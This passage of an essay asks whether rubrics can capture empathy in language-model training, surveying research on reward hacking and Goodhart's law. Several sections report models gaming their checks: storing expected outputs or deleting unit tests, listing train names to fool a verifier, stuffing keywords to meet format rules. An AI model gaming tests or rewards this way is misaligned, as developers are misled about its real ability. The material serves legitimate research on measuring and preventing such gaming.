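3. The fault lies in the list, not in the judge, the aggregation or the optimizer.
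4. No better list would have done.
5. So nobody can itemize the quality.

If premise 4 is true and no list would have worked, the conclusion follows whatever happened to this particular model. The other premises are useful only as evidence for premise 4, but they describe one list and premise 4 is about all lists.

### Whether the model met the criteria and lacks the quality

Training favours responses that pass the training judge, including those that pass by mistake, so the judge's verdict is weak evidence that a response meets the criteria. The verdict of a stronger judge that took no part in the training is better evidence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. The check measures the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger one rejects.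 A judge that is always a little too generous adds about the same amount to this share at every step, so the warning sign is a share that grows during training. The stronger judge can also be wrong, as the paper acknowledges.

The premise can fail badly, and a training run in which it does is not a test of the list. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak judge to train a model on medical questions, a panel of three frontier models came to unanimously reject about 65% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

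A judge can easily verify that a reply mentions a grief counsellor. But if the criterion is "responds sensitively to her situation", a competent judge who passes the reply has already found a good part of the quality in it, so it is hard to claim that the quality is missing. The argument therefore works best against lists of fairly thin criteria, and a critic can answer that a list with thicker criteria would have done better.

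It can also be hard to show that the response lacks the quality. Human raters may disagree, or may mark a reply down for being long or familiar even when it serves the user well. Model judges disagree too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared a trained and an untrained model's answers to science questions. One preferred the untrained model's answers about 1% of the time, and the other about 90%.

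Held-out criteria are slightly awkward evidence for undecomposability, because they are themselves a list. If we can tell that an answer is bad by checking it against a physician's written criteria, then a list was enough to detect the missing quality in that answer. The concept could still be undecomposable, since a list can catch some failures without covering every case. But the result suggests that a better list than the training rubric was available.

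### Whether the list is at fault

A response's score depends on the list, the judge and the aggregation, and training determines how strongly the model is optimized for high scores. Blaming the list for formulaic compliance requires showing that the other parts worked properly, or holding them fixed while changing the list.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise:

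$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$, the bias term, instead of $r_{\text{true}}$. This is a reasonable way to study judges, but it puts a rubric's important omissions in $B$ along with the judge's bias toward long answers. Premise 3 requires separating the two.

There is evidence on both sides of premise 3. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with a strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model while judges without it preferred the untrained one, so judge error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered about a third of the loss in medicine by regrouping the same criteria without changing their wording, so the list of criteria can't explain that third. The list may not explain all of the remaining two thirds either, since the new aggregation may have had faults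 of its own.

The optimizer is easier to rule out, at least partly, because one can test a rubric before any training. The bereavement rubric ranks the stock reply above the shorter one although nobody has optimized either, so training did not cause the error. If a rubric ranked ordinary replies correctly and went wrong only after hundreds of training steps, the optimization reading would be more plausible. Even then, a defender of the undecomposability reading could say that the list had always misjudged certain unusual replies, and that training only led the model to produce them.

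### From one list to every list

If the first three premises are true, it follows only that one list failed. Premise 4 amounts to the stronger claim that no list could succeed.

Premise 4 is usually false for a single user, because a developer who has read her message can write criteria to fit it. The argument therefore has to be about lists that people write in advance, for users whose situations they don't yet know.

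The philosophical case for shapelessness gives premise 4 little support. Its conclusion is only that there may be no non-evaluative pattern in what a thick concept applies to, and rubrics can use evaluative words anyway.

Väyrynen also extends his objection about pain to other non-evaluative words. Philosophers have struggled to analyse even "horse" and "red". In biology, a bodily structure may develop normally if a gene is lost but not if a few cells are lost. Biologists may therefore be unable to say what all instances of the structure have in common without using the vocabulary of structures. So even if premise 4 were true of empathy, the reason might have nothing to do with value.

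If the whole argument is sound, though, the most direct conclusion is that no list is robust, since a list would "have done" if training on it had produced the quality. If better judges and better aggregation wouldn't have saved the other lists either, it also follows that no list is complete.

The argument doesn't establish that empathy has no definition, since a definition may use terms that nobody could check item by item. It also can't show that empathy has no learnable pattern, because premise 2 requires someone who has learned to tell when a response lacks empathy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly deny that evaluative judgements reduce to observable features, yet think language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts.

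### How much one case of box-ticking tells us

*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) sets out Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, by which data support one hypothesis more than another if they are more probable under the first. Box-ticking is probable under all three readings, so it hardly favours any of them over the others.

To put rough numbers on this, treat the readings as rival claims about the main cause of box-ticking, and start by giving each a probability of one third. Suppose that box-ticking has a probability of 0.95 on the undecomposability reading, 0.90 on the faulty-rubric reading and 0.80 on the optimization reading, which is lower because a short training run might not cause much drift. (All the figures here are illustrative.) After someone observes box-ticking, the probability of the undecomposability reading is

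$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90+0.80} \approx 0.36$$

The other two come to about 0.34 and 0.30. It would take 43 independent cases of the same kind to make the undecomposability reading ten times as probable as the faulty-rubric reading, and real cases aren't independent, because developers use similar rubrics and judges.

Under the same assumptions, a model that trained on a rubric and didn't tick boxes would be more informative. The probabilities of that outcome are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so the probability of the undecomposability reading would fall from 0.33 to 0.14.

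Suppose that after observing box-ticking, a researcher combines the same criteria in a new way and most of the missing quality returns. Suppose also that this result has a probability of 0.10 on the undecomposability reading, 0.60 on the faulty-rubric reading and 0.20 on the optimization reading. The probabilities of the three readings then move to about 0.12, 0.68 and 0.20. If the quality doesn't return, they move instead to about 0.46, 0.19 and 0.35, so the optimization reading becomes more probable as well as the undecomposability reading.

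Some statisticians would object to using invented figures at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism as the view that one should only compare hypotheses, and only when the likelihoods are completely objective. Nobody has objective likelihoods for these readings. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these particular figures, because any three that are close together give nearly the same result for box-ticking.

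### What each reading predicts

Researchers can make at least five kinds of observation that might separate the readings.

| Observation | Undecomposability reading | Faulty-rubric reading | Optimization reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick and thin criteria, with a judge equally accurate on both | Models game the thick criteria more, if the judge relies on surface signs | No difference | No difference for equal amounts of training |
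| A holistic reward | Less formulaic replies, if the judge can recognize the quality | No clear prediction | Formulaic replies after enough training |
| The same criteria, recombined | Little improvement | Large improvement if the aggregation was at fault, otherwise little | Perhaps slower drift; no clear prediction about size |
| Successive refinement of the rubric | Improvement stops well short of the quality | Improvement continues until little is missing | Improvement at first, then renewed drift with more training |
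| Reworded, hidden or independent criteria | Success on rewordings, failure on independent criteria | Failure where the rubric or judge was defective | Success early in training, failure later |

The undecomposability reading predicts that models will game thick criteria, such as sensitivity, more than criteria such as a 200-word limit. If sensitive replies share no feature that a judge can check, the judge may rely on signs such as condolences, which a model can produce without being sensitive. A model can't fake a reply of under 200 words in the same way. But a language model used as the judge may have learned to recognize sensitivity directly, as people do, and then the undecomposability reading gives no reason to expect extra gaming. It is also hard to make the judge equally accurate on both criteria, because human raters may agree less about sensitivity than about word counts.

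A holistic reward separates the undecomposability and optimization readings fairly well. If a model produces stock empathy when there was never a checklist, itemizing can't have caused it in that model. A defender of the undecomposability reading could say that the reward model had formed a crude internal list, but that would turn the reading into a claim about learned scores in general, which is close to the optimization reading. The faulty-rubric reading makes no clear prediction, since there is no rubric and the holistic reward may be good or bad.

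Recombining the criteria is a good test only if the judge's role stays narrow. If the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall mark, it may supply the missing evaluation itself, in which case an improvement would not rule out undecomposability. A rule that gives credit for a group of criteria only when all of them hold leaves the judge less room to do this.

All three readings are consistent with a model failing on independently written criteria, so a single test at the end of training does little to distinguish them. Testing at several points is more useful, because only the optimization reading predicts that a model will do well at first and then get worse even if the rubric stays the same.

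### Repeated failure after repeated repair

Defenders of the undecomposability reading can accept that one failed list proves little. Their best reply is that repeated failure is inductive evidence. If capable people keep repairing a rubric, and models keep satisfying it in new ways without empathy, the best explanation may eventually be that no adequate list exists.

Philosophers have argued this way about knowledge. The traditional definition was justified true belief, but someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment has a justified true belief about the time and still doesn't know what time it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes attempts to repair the definition after Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper. One proposal added that the belief must not be inferred from a falsehood. But a man who mistakes a lifelike robot for a dog, while a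 real dog sits out of sight nearby, may be right that there's a dog in the field without inferring it from anything, yet not know it. Other proposals required that the person wouldn't hold the belief if it were false, or couldn't easily have been wrong, and philosophers offered counterexamples to these as well.

Timothy Williamson takes this record as inductive evidence that nobody can define knowledge by a traditional conjunction of conditions. *Williamson on Defining Knowledge* (2020) argues that there is no adequate evidence of any other kind for that claim. Williamson also offers his own definition in a different form, so decades of failed repairs have persuaded him only that one form of definition fails, not that knowledge is indefinable. Similarly, a series of failed weighted sums would count mainly against weighted sums.

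In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) analyse a closely related inference, from scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory to the truth of that theory. They show that under fairly weak assumptions the failure is evidence for the theory, because failure is more likely when there are few alternatives to find. However, failure is also more likely when the problem is very hard, so it raises the probability of that explanation too, possibly by more. In a blog post, Dawid and colleagues say that the support for the theory may be substantial or may "only be a tiny little bit".

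The same problem affects rubrics. We can compare three hypotheses, again with equal priors and illustrative figures: no adequate list exists, one exists and each serious repair has a 20% chance of finding it, or one exists and each repair has a 1% chance. After 20 independent failures, their probabilities are about 0.55, 0.01 and 0.45. The failures have nearly ruled out a list that is easy to find, but they barely help us tell whether no list exists or one is very hard to find. It would take about 230 failures to make the first hypothesis ten times as probable as the third. If the only alternative were a list that each repair had a 20% chance of finding, 11 failures would be enough for the same ratio.

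Counting failed repairs can't settle the question, because nobody knows how likely a given repair is to succeed. The pattern of failures is more informative. If the gap between the rubric score and human judgement falls from 28 points to 20, then 14, then 10, further repairs will probably close most of it. If it falls to 20 and stays there through ten more repairs, the undecomposability reading becomes more credible. The repairs also need to be of different kinds, including new criteria, better judges, penalties and other ways of combining verdicts, preferably made by separate teams and with the amount of training held fixed.

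Two comparisons would strengthen the induction considerably. The first is whether the same teams, with the same effort, can write robust rubrics for a complex quality that isn't evaluative, such as sounding like a newspaper report from the 1920s. This adapts a suggestion by Dawid and colleagues, who propose estimating how many alternatives a theory has from the record of similar theories. If the teams succeed, the difficulty of the task becomes a less plausible explanation for the failures with empathy. The second is whether a holistic reward produces empathy in the same model. If it does, the model's own limits don't explain the failures. Together with a dozen varied repairs that level off, these results would be a serious argument that no list people can realistically write is robust, though they wouldn't prove that no robust list exists.

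Published work falls well short of this. Mahmoud and colleagues leave several obvious repairs for future work, including reweighting the criteria, adding targeted penalties and updating the rubric during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a series of repairs. Its six variants scored roughly 9 to 11 points above the ordinary weighted sum on the physicians' held-out criteria, but still far below the untrained model. All six started from the same underlying criteria and used the same training judge, so their similar scores are at most weak evidence of levelling off.

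## Ordinary optimization pressure, and whether thick criteria are gamed more than thin ones

Models learn to pass unit tests without writing working programs, and to obey format rules without answering the question. The optimization reading predicts that models will game checks like these, even though they contain no value words. Failed repairs to an empathy rubric are therefore weaker evidence that thick concepts resist decomposition than they would be if only rubrics for qualities like empathy failed. Whether models game thick criteria more than thin ones is a separate question.

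### Why proxies drift

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The regressional variant can occur whenever the score is a noisy measure of quality. If a score is the sum of quality and an independent error that varies just as much, a reply that scores 10 points above average will typically be only about 5 points better than average. Selecting for the score still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds among ordinary replies fails at the extremes.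 Replies that name one feeling may be more empathetic than replies that name none, but a reply that names twelve is probably worse than either.

In the causal variant, the measured feature accompanies the quality without producing it. Attentive people may tend to mention the dead person's name, but inserting the name doesn't make a reply attentive. The adversarial variant involves another party with its own aims, such as a company that trains its model on the rubric its customers use to compare products.

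Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave reward hacking a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward and average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

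"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy reward can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy in the same order. Almost no realistic rubric meets that condition.

The definition is very strict, though. Suppose a rubric passes only excellent replies and fails many good ones. A model at first writes good replies that all fail, and later writes one excellent reply for every 99 bad ones. Its proxy reward has risen and its true reward has fallen, so the rubric is hackable, even though a model with a perfect score would write only excellent replies. The theorem shows that drift is possible for nearly every proxy, but not that training will produce it.

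Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) explain in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* why drift might be likely. In their model, several attributes contribute to what a person wants, the attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy leaves some of them out. A version with two attributes is easy to work through. Suppose a reply to the bereaved daughter has exactly 100 words, of which $a$ acknowledge her feelings and $b$ deal with the eulogy. Both are valuable, with diminishing returns:

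$$U = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad a + b = 100$$

The reward counts only $a$. The untrained model starts at $a = 20$, where $U$ is about 13.4. As training pushes $a$ up to 50, $U$ rises to 14.1, because the original reply had too little acknowledgement. After that, each added word of acknowledgement displaces a more valuable word about the eulogy. $U$ is back to 13.4 at $a = 80$ and falls to 10 at $a = 100$, while the reward keeps rising throughout.

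The loss stops at 10 here because a reply can't contain fewer than zero words about the eulogy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes can get worse without limit, indefinite optimization can make the outcome arbitrarily bad, under certain conditions on costs and returns. The argument depends on the attributes competing. If replies could be any length and readers never tired, more acknowledgement wouldn't have to mean less about the eulogy. The argument doesn't require the omitted attribute to be evaluative.

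Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such a curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people to rate every output would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

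$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and the curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Larger proxy models did better. None of these rewards contained a checklist, so itemizing can't have caused the decline. But the gold standard was itself a model, and the language models were small by current standards.

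### Unit tests and logic puzzles

Programmers use unit tests to check that a program gives the right output for particular inputs. A model can pass these tests without solving the problem if it stores the expected outputs, deletes the test or makes the program exit early. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025) used *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models take such shortcuts. Its unit tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

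Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a subtler case, in which the model doesn't interfere with the checker. Each of their puzzles describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program applies the rule and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains. The list isn't a general rule, but the program makes no error in accepting it, because it produces the correct labels.

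To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes, while a list of the old names fails. Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the first check and failed the second. GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting gave more than 80, and GPT-5 nano gave 368.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program decides whether a response earns the reward. Models they believed were trained without it, such as GPT-4o, took no shortcuts, but neither did two of the three Olmo models trained with it. The third, a version trained for longer, gave 13 shortcut answers, which fits the view that optimization pressure produces them.

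Their training experiment is stronger evidence of a causal link. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one on the ordinary check and one on the check with new names. In the first copy, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart out of a maximum of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

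An answer could also pass the second check without containing a general rule. It could describe every eastbound train in full and join the descriptions with "or", and it would still work with new names. So the experiment shows that the second copy did not come to rely on names, but not that it always found the pattern.

### Format rules

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that a short program can check, such as using a keyword a certain number of times. The usual test, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. On the new IFBench, which has 58 other types, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The models had learned the familiar constraints much better than the general skill. Their responses really did meet the familiar constraints,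 so this isn't quite gaming, but anyone who used IFEval scores to judge how well a model follows format instructions in general would be misled.

Training on such checks produced clearer gaming. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The overoptimized response that Pyatkin and colleagues reproduce repeats the required keywords over and over in bold.

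Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran a similar experiment on five configurations of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A language model scored each response from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the underlying request. Both teams also tried adding a signal of answer quality to the reward.

| Measure | Before training | Format checks only | Format checks plus a quality signal |
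|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues: IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| Pyatkin and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answers | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| Yoon and colleagues: IFBench | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 |
| Yoon and colleagues: quality of the answer (1–10) | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Much larger models behave similarly. When Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request on its own, its answer averaged 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When they also required the answer to include exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00.

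Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because a few constraints make a good answer nearly impossible. For example, it's hard to write a usable recipe without repeating a word. But answers that already met their constraints before training also lost 1.26 points of quality on average, so meeting new constraints can't explain the whole decline.

Yoon and colleagues also tested weaker optimization by increasing the penalty for moving away from the original model. On their smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left the constraint score at 23.0, compared with 22.2 before training and 41.4 under the ordinary penalty. The stronger penalty therefore prevented the damage, but also nearly all of the learning. Changing the reward worked better, with a constraint score of 28.8 and no loss of quality, so the damage came from an incomplete reward as well as from strong optimization.

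The response in the DeepSeek example does contain five numbers, so it met the criterion, but the model sacrificed something that the constraint check left out, as in the 100-word example. With a criterion like "responds sensitively", a model can also fool the judge into passing a reply that isn't sensitive. Researchers who count only fooled judges will find almost no gaming of format rules, but they will find a lot if they count damage to the whole answer. To compare thick and thin criteria, they have to count the same thing for both.

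### What happens to different types of criteria in training

None of these studies compares how often models game criteria about tone, empathy or fairness with how often they game criteria about facts and format. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest. They used a language model to sort 12,956 medical rubric items by what the judge has to check, and reported how often responses met each type of item before and after training.

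| Type of criterion | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Has a certain style or way of communicating | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
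| Avoids something undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The style category is the closest to thick. It includes items such as using clear language that a layperson can understand, though it also covers formatting. Style rose by about 6 points, while disclaimers, which are fairly thin, rose by 35. On HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, disclaimers rose by 11 points and style by 1.

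These pass rates don't establish that models game thin criteria more, because they don't separate gaming from real improvement. A model that starts telling patients to see a doctor may be adding boilerplate, or it may be giving advice it should have given all along. The types of criteria also differ in their starting rates, their weights and probably their difficulty.

### A fair comparison

A better experiment would use pairs of criteria, one thick and one thin. For the bereaved daughter, the thick criterion could be "addresses what is hardest about this user's situation". The thin one could come from programming, such as "gives the right output for inputs that the instructions don't list". Researchers would train copies of the same model on each criterion for the same number of steps. At several points, people would check a sample of the responses that had newly passed. The gaming rate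 would be the share they reject for lacking what the criterion's author was looking for. To attribute a difference in that rate to thickness, the researchers would have to match the two criteria in each pair on at least judge accuracy, starting pass rate, how hard it is to comply honestly, and weight.

Judge accuracy is probably the most important of these. Suppose 40% of responses meet each criterion and the judge passes all of them, but it also wrongly passes 2% of the rest on the thin criterion and 15% on the thick one. Then about 3% of the passes on the thin criterion are undeserved, compared with about 18% on the thick one. This sixfold difference exists before any training and comes entirely from the judge. Training can make a judge's errors more common. Mahmoud and colleagues found about seven times as many undeserved passes under a weak judge as under a strong one, with the same types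 of rubric.

The readers who check the passing replies can also create a false difference. If careful readers often disagree about whether a reply is sensitive, some will reject replies that others would have accepted, and those replies will be counted as gaming. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by giving the same readers passing replies from the untrained model. If the readers reject 12% of those and 20% of the trained model's passing replies, training accounts for at most the additional 8 percentage points.

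One judge may be easier to exploit than another that is equally accurate. Suppose the first judge wrongly passes a random 10% of bad replies, and the second wrongly passes every bad reply that contains "I hear you", which before training is also 10% of them. A model can learn to get all its bad replies past the second judge by writing "I hear you" every time, but the first judge's errors have no pattern for it to learn.

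This distinction may explain part of a dispute about checkers that are programs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of what happens when a checker accepts wrong answers. On the first, reinforcement learning is robust to these errors, as supported by tests that added noise of up to 20%. On the second, it amplifies them, and the evidence includes experiments with systematic errors. Judges of sensitivity may well make more systematic errors than judges of word counts, because they have more surface signs to rely on. A fair comparison would have to match the pattern of errors as well as the overall rate.

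GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so a criterion's starting pass rate affects how strongly training acts on it. If a model meets a criterion 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain a pass, so training rarely reinforces meeting it. At a 50% pass rate, almost every group contains both passes and failures. A model has little to gain from gaming a criterion that nearly all its responses already meet.

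In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, style criteria started much higher than disclaimers, so they had less room to rise. That doesn't explain the whole difference in gains, since disclaimers closed 47% of the gap to a perfect pass rate and style criteria closed only 12%.

Researchers might be able to match thick criteria with suitable thin ones before training anything. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, built a network that reads a prompt and a criterion and predicts how difficult the criterion is and how well it separates better responses from worse ones. They use these predictions to combine verdicts into a reward, but the predictions could also help with the matching.

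A shortcut is attractive only if it is easier than honestly meeting the criterion. A model can keep an answer under 200 words as easily as it could fake doing so. Working out what a stranger finds painful is harder, but so is finding the rule behind a complicated set of trains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the related argument that, in a weighted sum, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same score as a reminder to drink water, although the reminder takes almost no skill.

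Helff and colleagues' puzzles indicate how large this effect can be. GPT-5 nano took no shortcuts on the 250 easiest puzzles and 184 (74%) on the 250 hardest, though the same thin check applied throughout. Someone who compared sensitivity with word counts could find an equally large difference and wrongly attribute it to the value word.

We can roughly measure how hard a criterion is to meet by showing it to an untrained model and counting how often the model then meets it. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with whole rubrics, and the untrained model's score on the medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The model could therefore already do much of what those rubrics required. A matched study would need the same figure for each criterion separately.

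Weight is the easiest to match. On Gunjal and colleagues' scale, a shortcut on an essential criterion earns more than three times as much reward as one on an optional criterion. If developers tend to mark "responds sensitively" as essential and "uses headings" as optional, models may game sensitivity more for that reason alone.

Defenders of the undecomposability reading can object that matching criteria on judge accuracy removes the effect they want to show, since they expect judges to be unreliable about sensitivity. Matching would also limit the study to thick criteria on which people mostly agree, and these may be the easiest to itemize.

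That seems right, so researchers should report the difference in gaming both with and without matching. If it disappears once the judges are equally accurate, then models game thick criteria more because judges are worse at applying them, and a better judge would help. The remaining dispute would be about whether anyone can build one. If a difference remains after matching on judge accuracy, difficulty and weight, the view that thick concepts can't be decomposed becomes more credible.

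### Whether developers can close a gap once they find it

Even if models game thick and thin criteria equally often, the gaps could differ in how hard they are to close. Helff and colleagues closed theirs with a single change to the checker. They could do this because they knew exactly what was wrong with the shortcut: it depended on names.

Developers who score programs can similarly add tests hidden from the model and look for faults in the checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for these faults by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to find errors. It targets faults such as running only the visible tests, or treating whatever a program prints as evidence that it works.

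The gap left by format rules was harder to close, although the rules were thin. Neither team closed it by adding more format rules. Pyatkin and colleagues raised or lowered the reward according to the overall score a general reward model gave the response. Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for answers to which the original model would have given a reasonably high probability if the request had no constraints. Both repairs recovered most or all of the lost quality but sacrificed much of the improvement in following constraints.

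The second repair also needed limits. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood, their smallest model gamed the reward by writing repetitive text more than three times as long as before. The quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 1.91, slightly worse than with format checks alone.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated finding and closing gaps in rubrics. One language model writes a bad response that gets full marks on the rubric, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the response gets full marks for naming Paris as the capital of France, even though it puts Paris in Asia, because the original rubric checks only the name. The process runs for up to seven rounds. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubrics.

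Yang and colleagues also tested how often a rubric gives the better of two existing answers a higher score. Compared with rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt, repaired rubrics were more accurate by 12 to 13 points on three sets of questions about knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, by about 4 points on two sets of conversations, and by about 3 points on two sets about programming. One might expect the smaller gain on conversations if gaps in thick criteria were harder to close, but repairs helped about as little with programming, where value words play almost no part. The subject matter clearly affects how much repairs help, but the gains don't divide between thick and thin criteria.

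Developers also have to notice a gap before they can close it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training is sometimes not enough to tell which accepted responses are correct, so developers need independent labels for at least some of them. They can get these labels for code by running more tests, but for empathy they have to ask people. If people disagree about one reply in ten, a gap of a few points will be very hard to detect.

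Researchers could extend the matched comparison to test whether gaps close more easily in thin criteria than in thick ones. After each round of training, they would repair both criteria, train a fresh copy of the model and measure the gaming rate again. If the gaps in the thin criteria closed within three rounds, while those in equally difficult thick criteria remained after ten, optimization pressure alone would not explain the difference. If both closed at about the same rate, it would be hard to argue that value words make a rubric especially difficult to repair.

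## Formulaic empathy under rewards that contain no checklist

Holistic rewards can serve as a control because itemizing criteria can't explain stock replies from a model that was never trained on a checklist. A clean test would train two copies of one model, one on a rubric and the other on the preferences of people who had never seen a list of criteria. The existing evidence is messier. It comes from finished models, which developers usually train on several kinds of reward at once, an experiment whose "preferences" were based on a checklist, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew.

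### A template for comforting strangers

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people reply to Reddit users who want support. They sorted phrases in the replies into ten "tactics": emotional expression ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), validation, paraphrasing, empowerment, reappraisal, advice, information, questioning, self-disclosure and offers of assistance. A tactic is a phrase's function, so two replies with no words in common can have the same sequence of tactics.

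In Study 1, 27 people with a background in psychology wrote 290 replies to 101 posts, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 303. Human raters marked the tactics. The team then searched for an order of tactics that fit as much of the models' writing as possible, and wrote it as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use for patterns in text:

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

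Each letter is a tactic. Square brackets mean "any of these", a plus sign means "one or more" and a question mark means "optional". A matching reply may open with an emotional expression (X). It then paraphrases (P) and validates (V) in any mix, and may add another emotional expression or some empowerment (E). After that, it alternates between two groups of tactics. The first contains advice (A), information (I) and paraphrasing, and the second contains validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal (R). A reply also matches if it ends after any complete stage from the first advice group onwards.

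Study 2 tested the same template on replies to 1,000 new posts, using newer versions of the three models. For the human replies, the team used the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words. A language model tagged the replies.

| Writer | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply that the template covers |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people with a psychology background | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
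| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Study 1: Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| Study 2: GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Study 2: Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The template is looser than it looks, because after the opening it accepts seven of the ten tactics in any order. Its two alternating groups together include all seven. A reply fails if it opens differently, or if it includes a question, a personal story or an offer of help before the pattern is complete. The opening accounts for most of the template's separation of human from model replies. It rules out 39% of the human replies in Study 1 and 88% of the Reddit comments, compared with 8 to 12% of the model replies in Study 1 and 12 to 38% in Study 2.

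The 6% figure for Reddit is a little unfair because about 68% of the commenters disclosed something about themselves, which the template has no place for and a language model can't honestly do. The 40% figure is a better comparison, but the people were told to write as a close friend, while the models were told to write as a peer supporter. Responses from 27 writers will also vary more than responses from one model.

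Still, models from three developers converged on much the same structure. Gueorguieva and colleagues don't identify which rewards, if any, produced it, so the result doesn't show that preference training was responsible. The models may have learned it from human writing, since some people use it too.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer GPT and Qwen models matched the template less often than their predecessors. The habit may be fading, but the team had fitted the template to the replies in Study 1, and some drop is normal when a template is applied to new data. The automatic tagger also made more errors than the human raters would have, especially on reappraisal.

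### What it means that people like the template

In Study 1, 500 other people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the replies from Llama and Qwen were shorter than the human ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI.

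These ratings don't depend on any rubric, and by their standard the template is empathetic. So anyone who cites it as an example of fake empathy has to explain why the raters were wrong.

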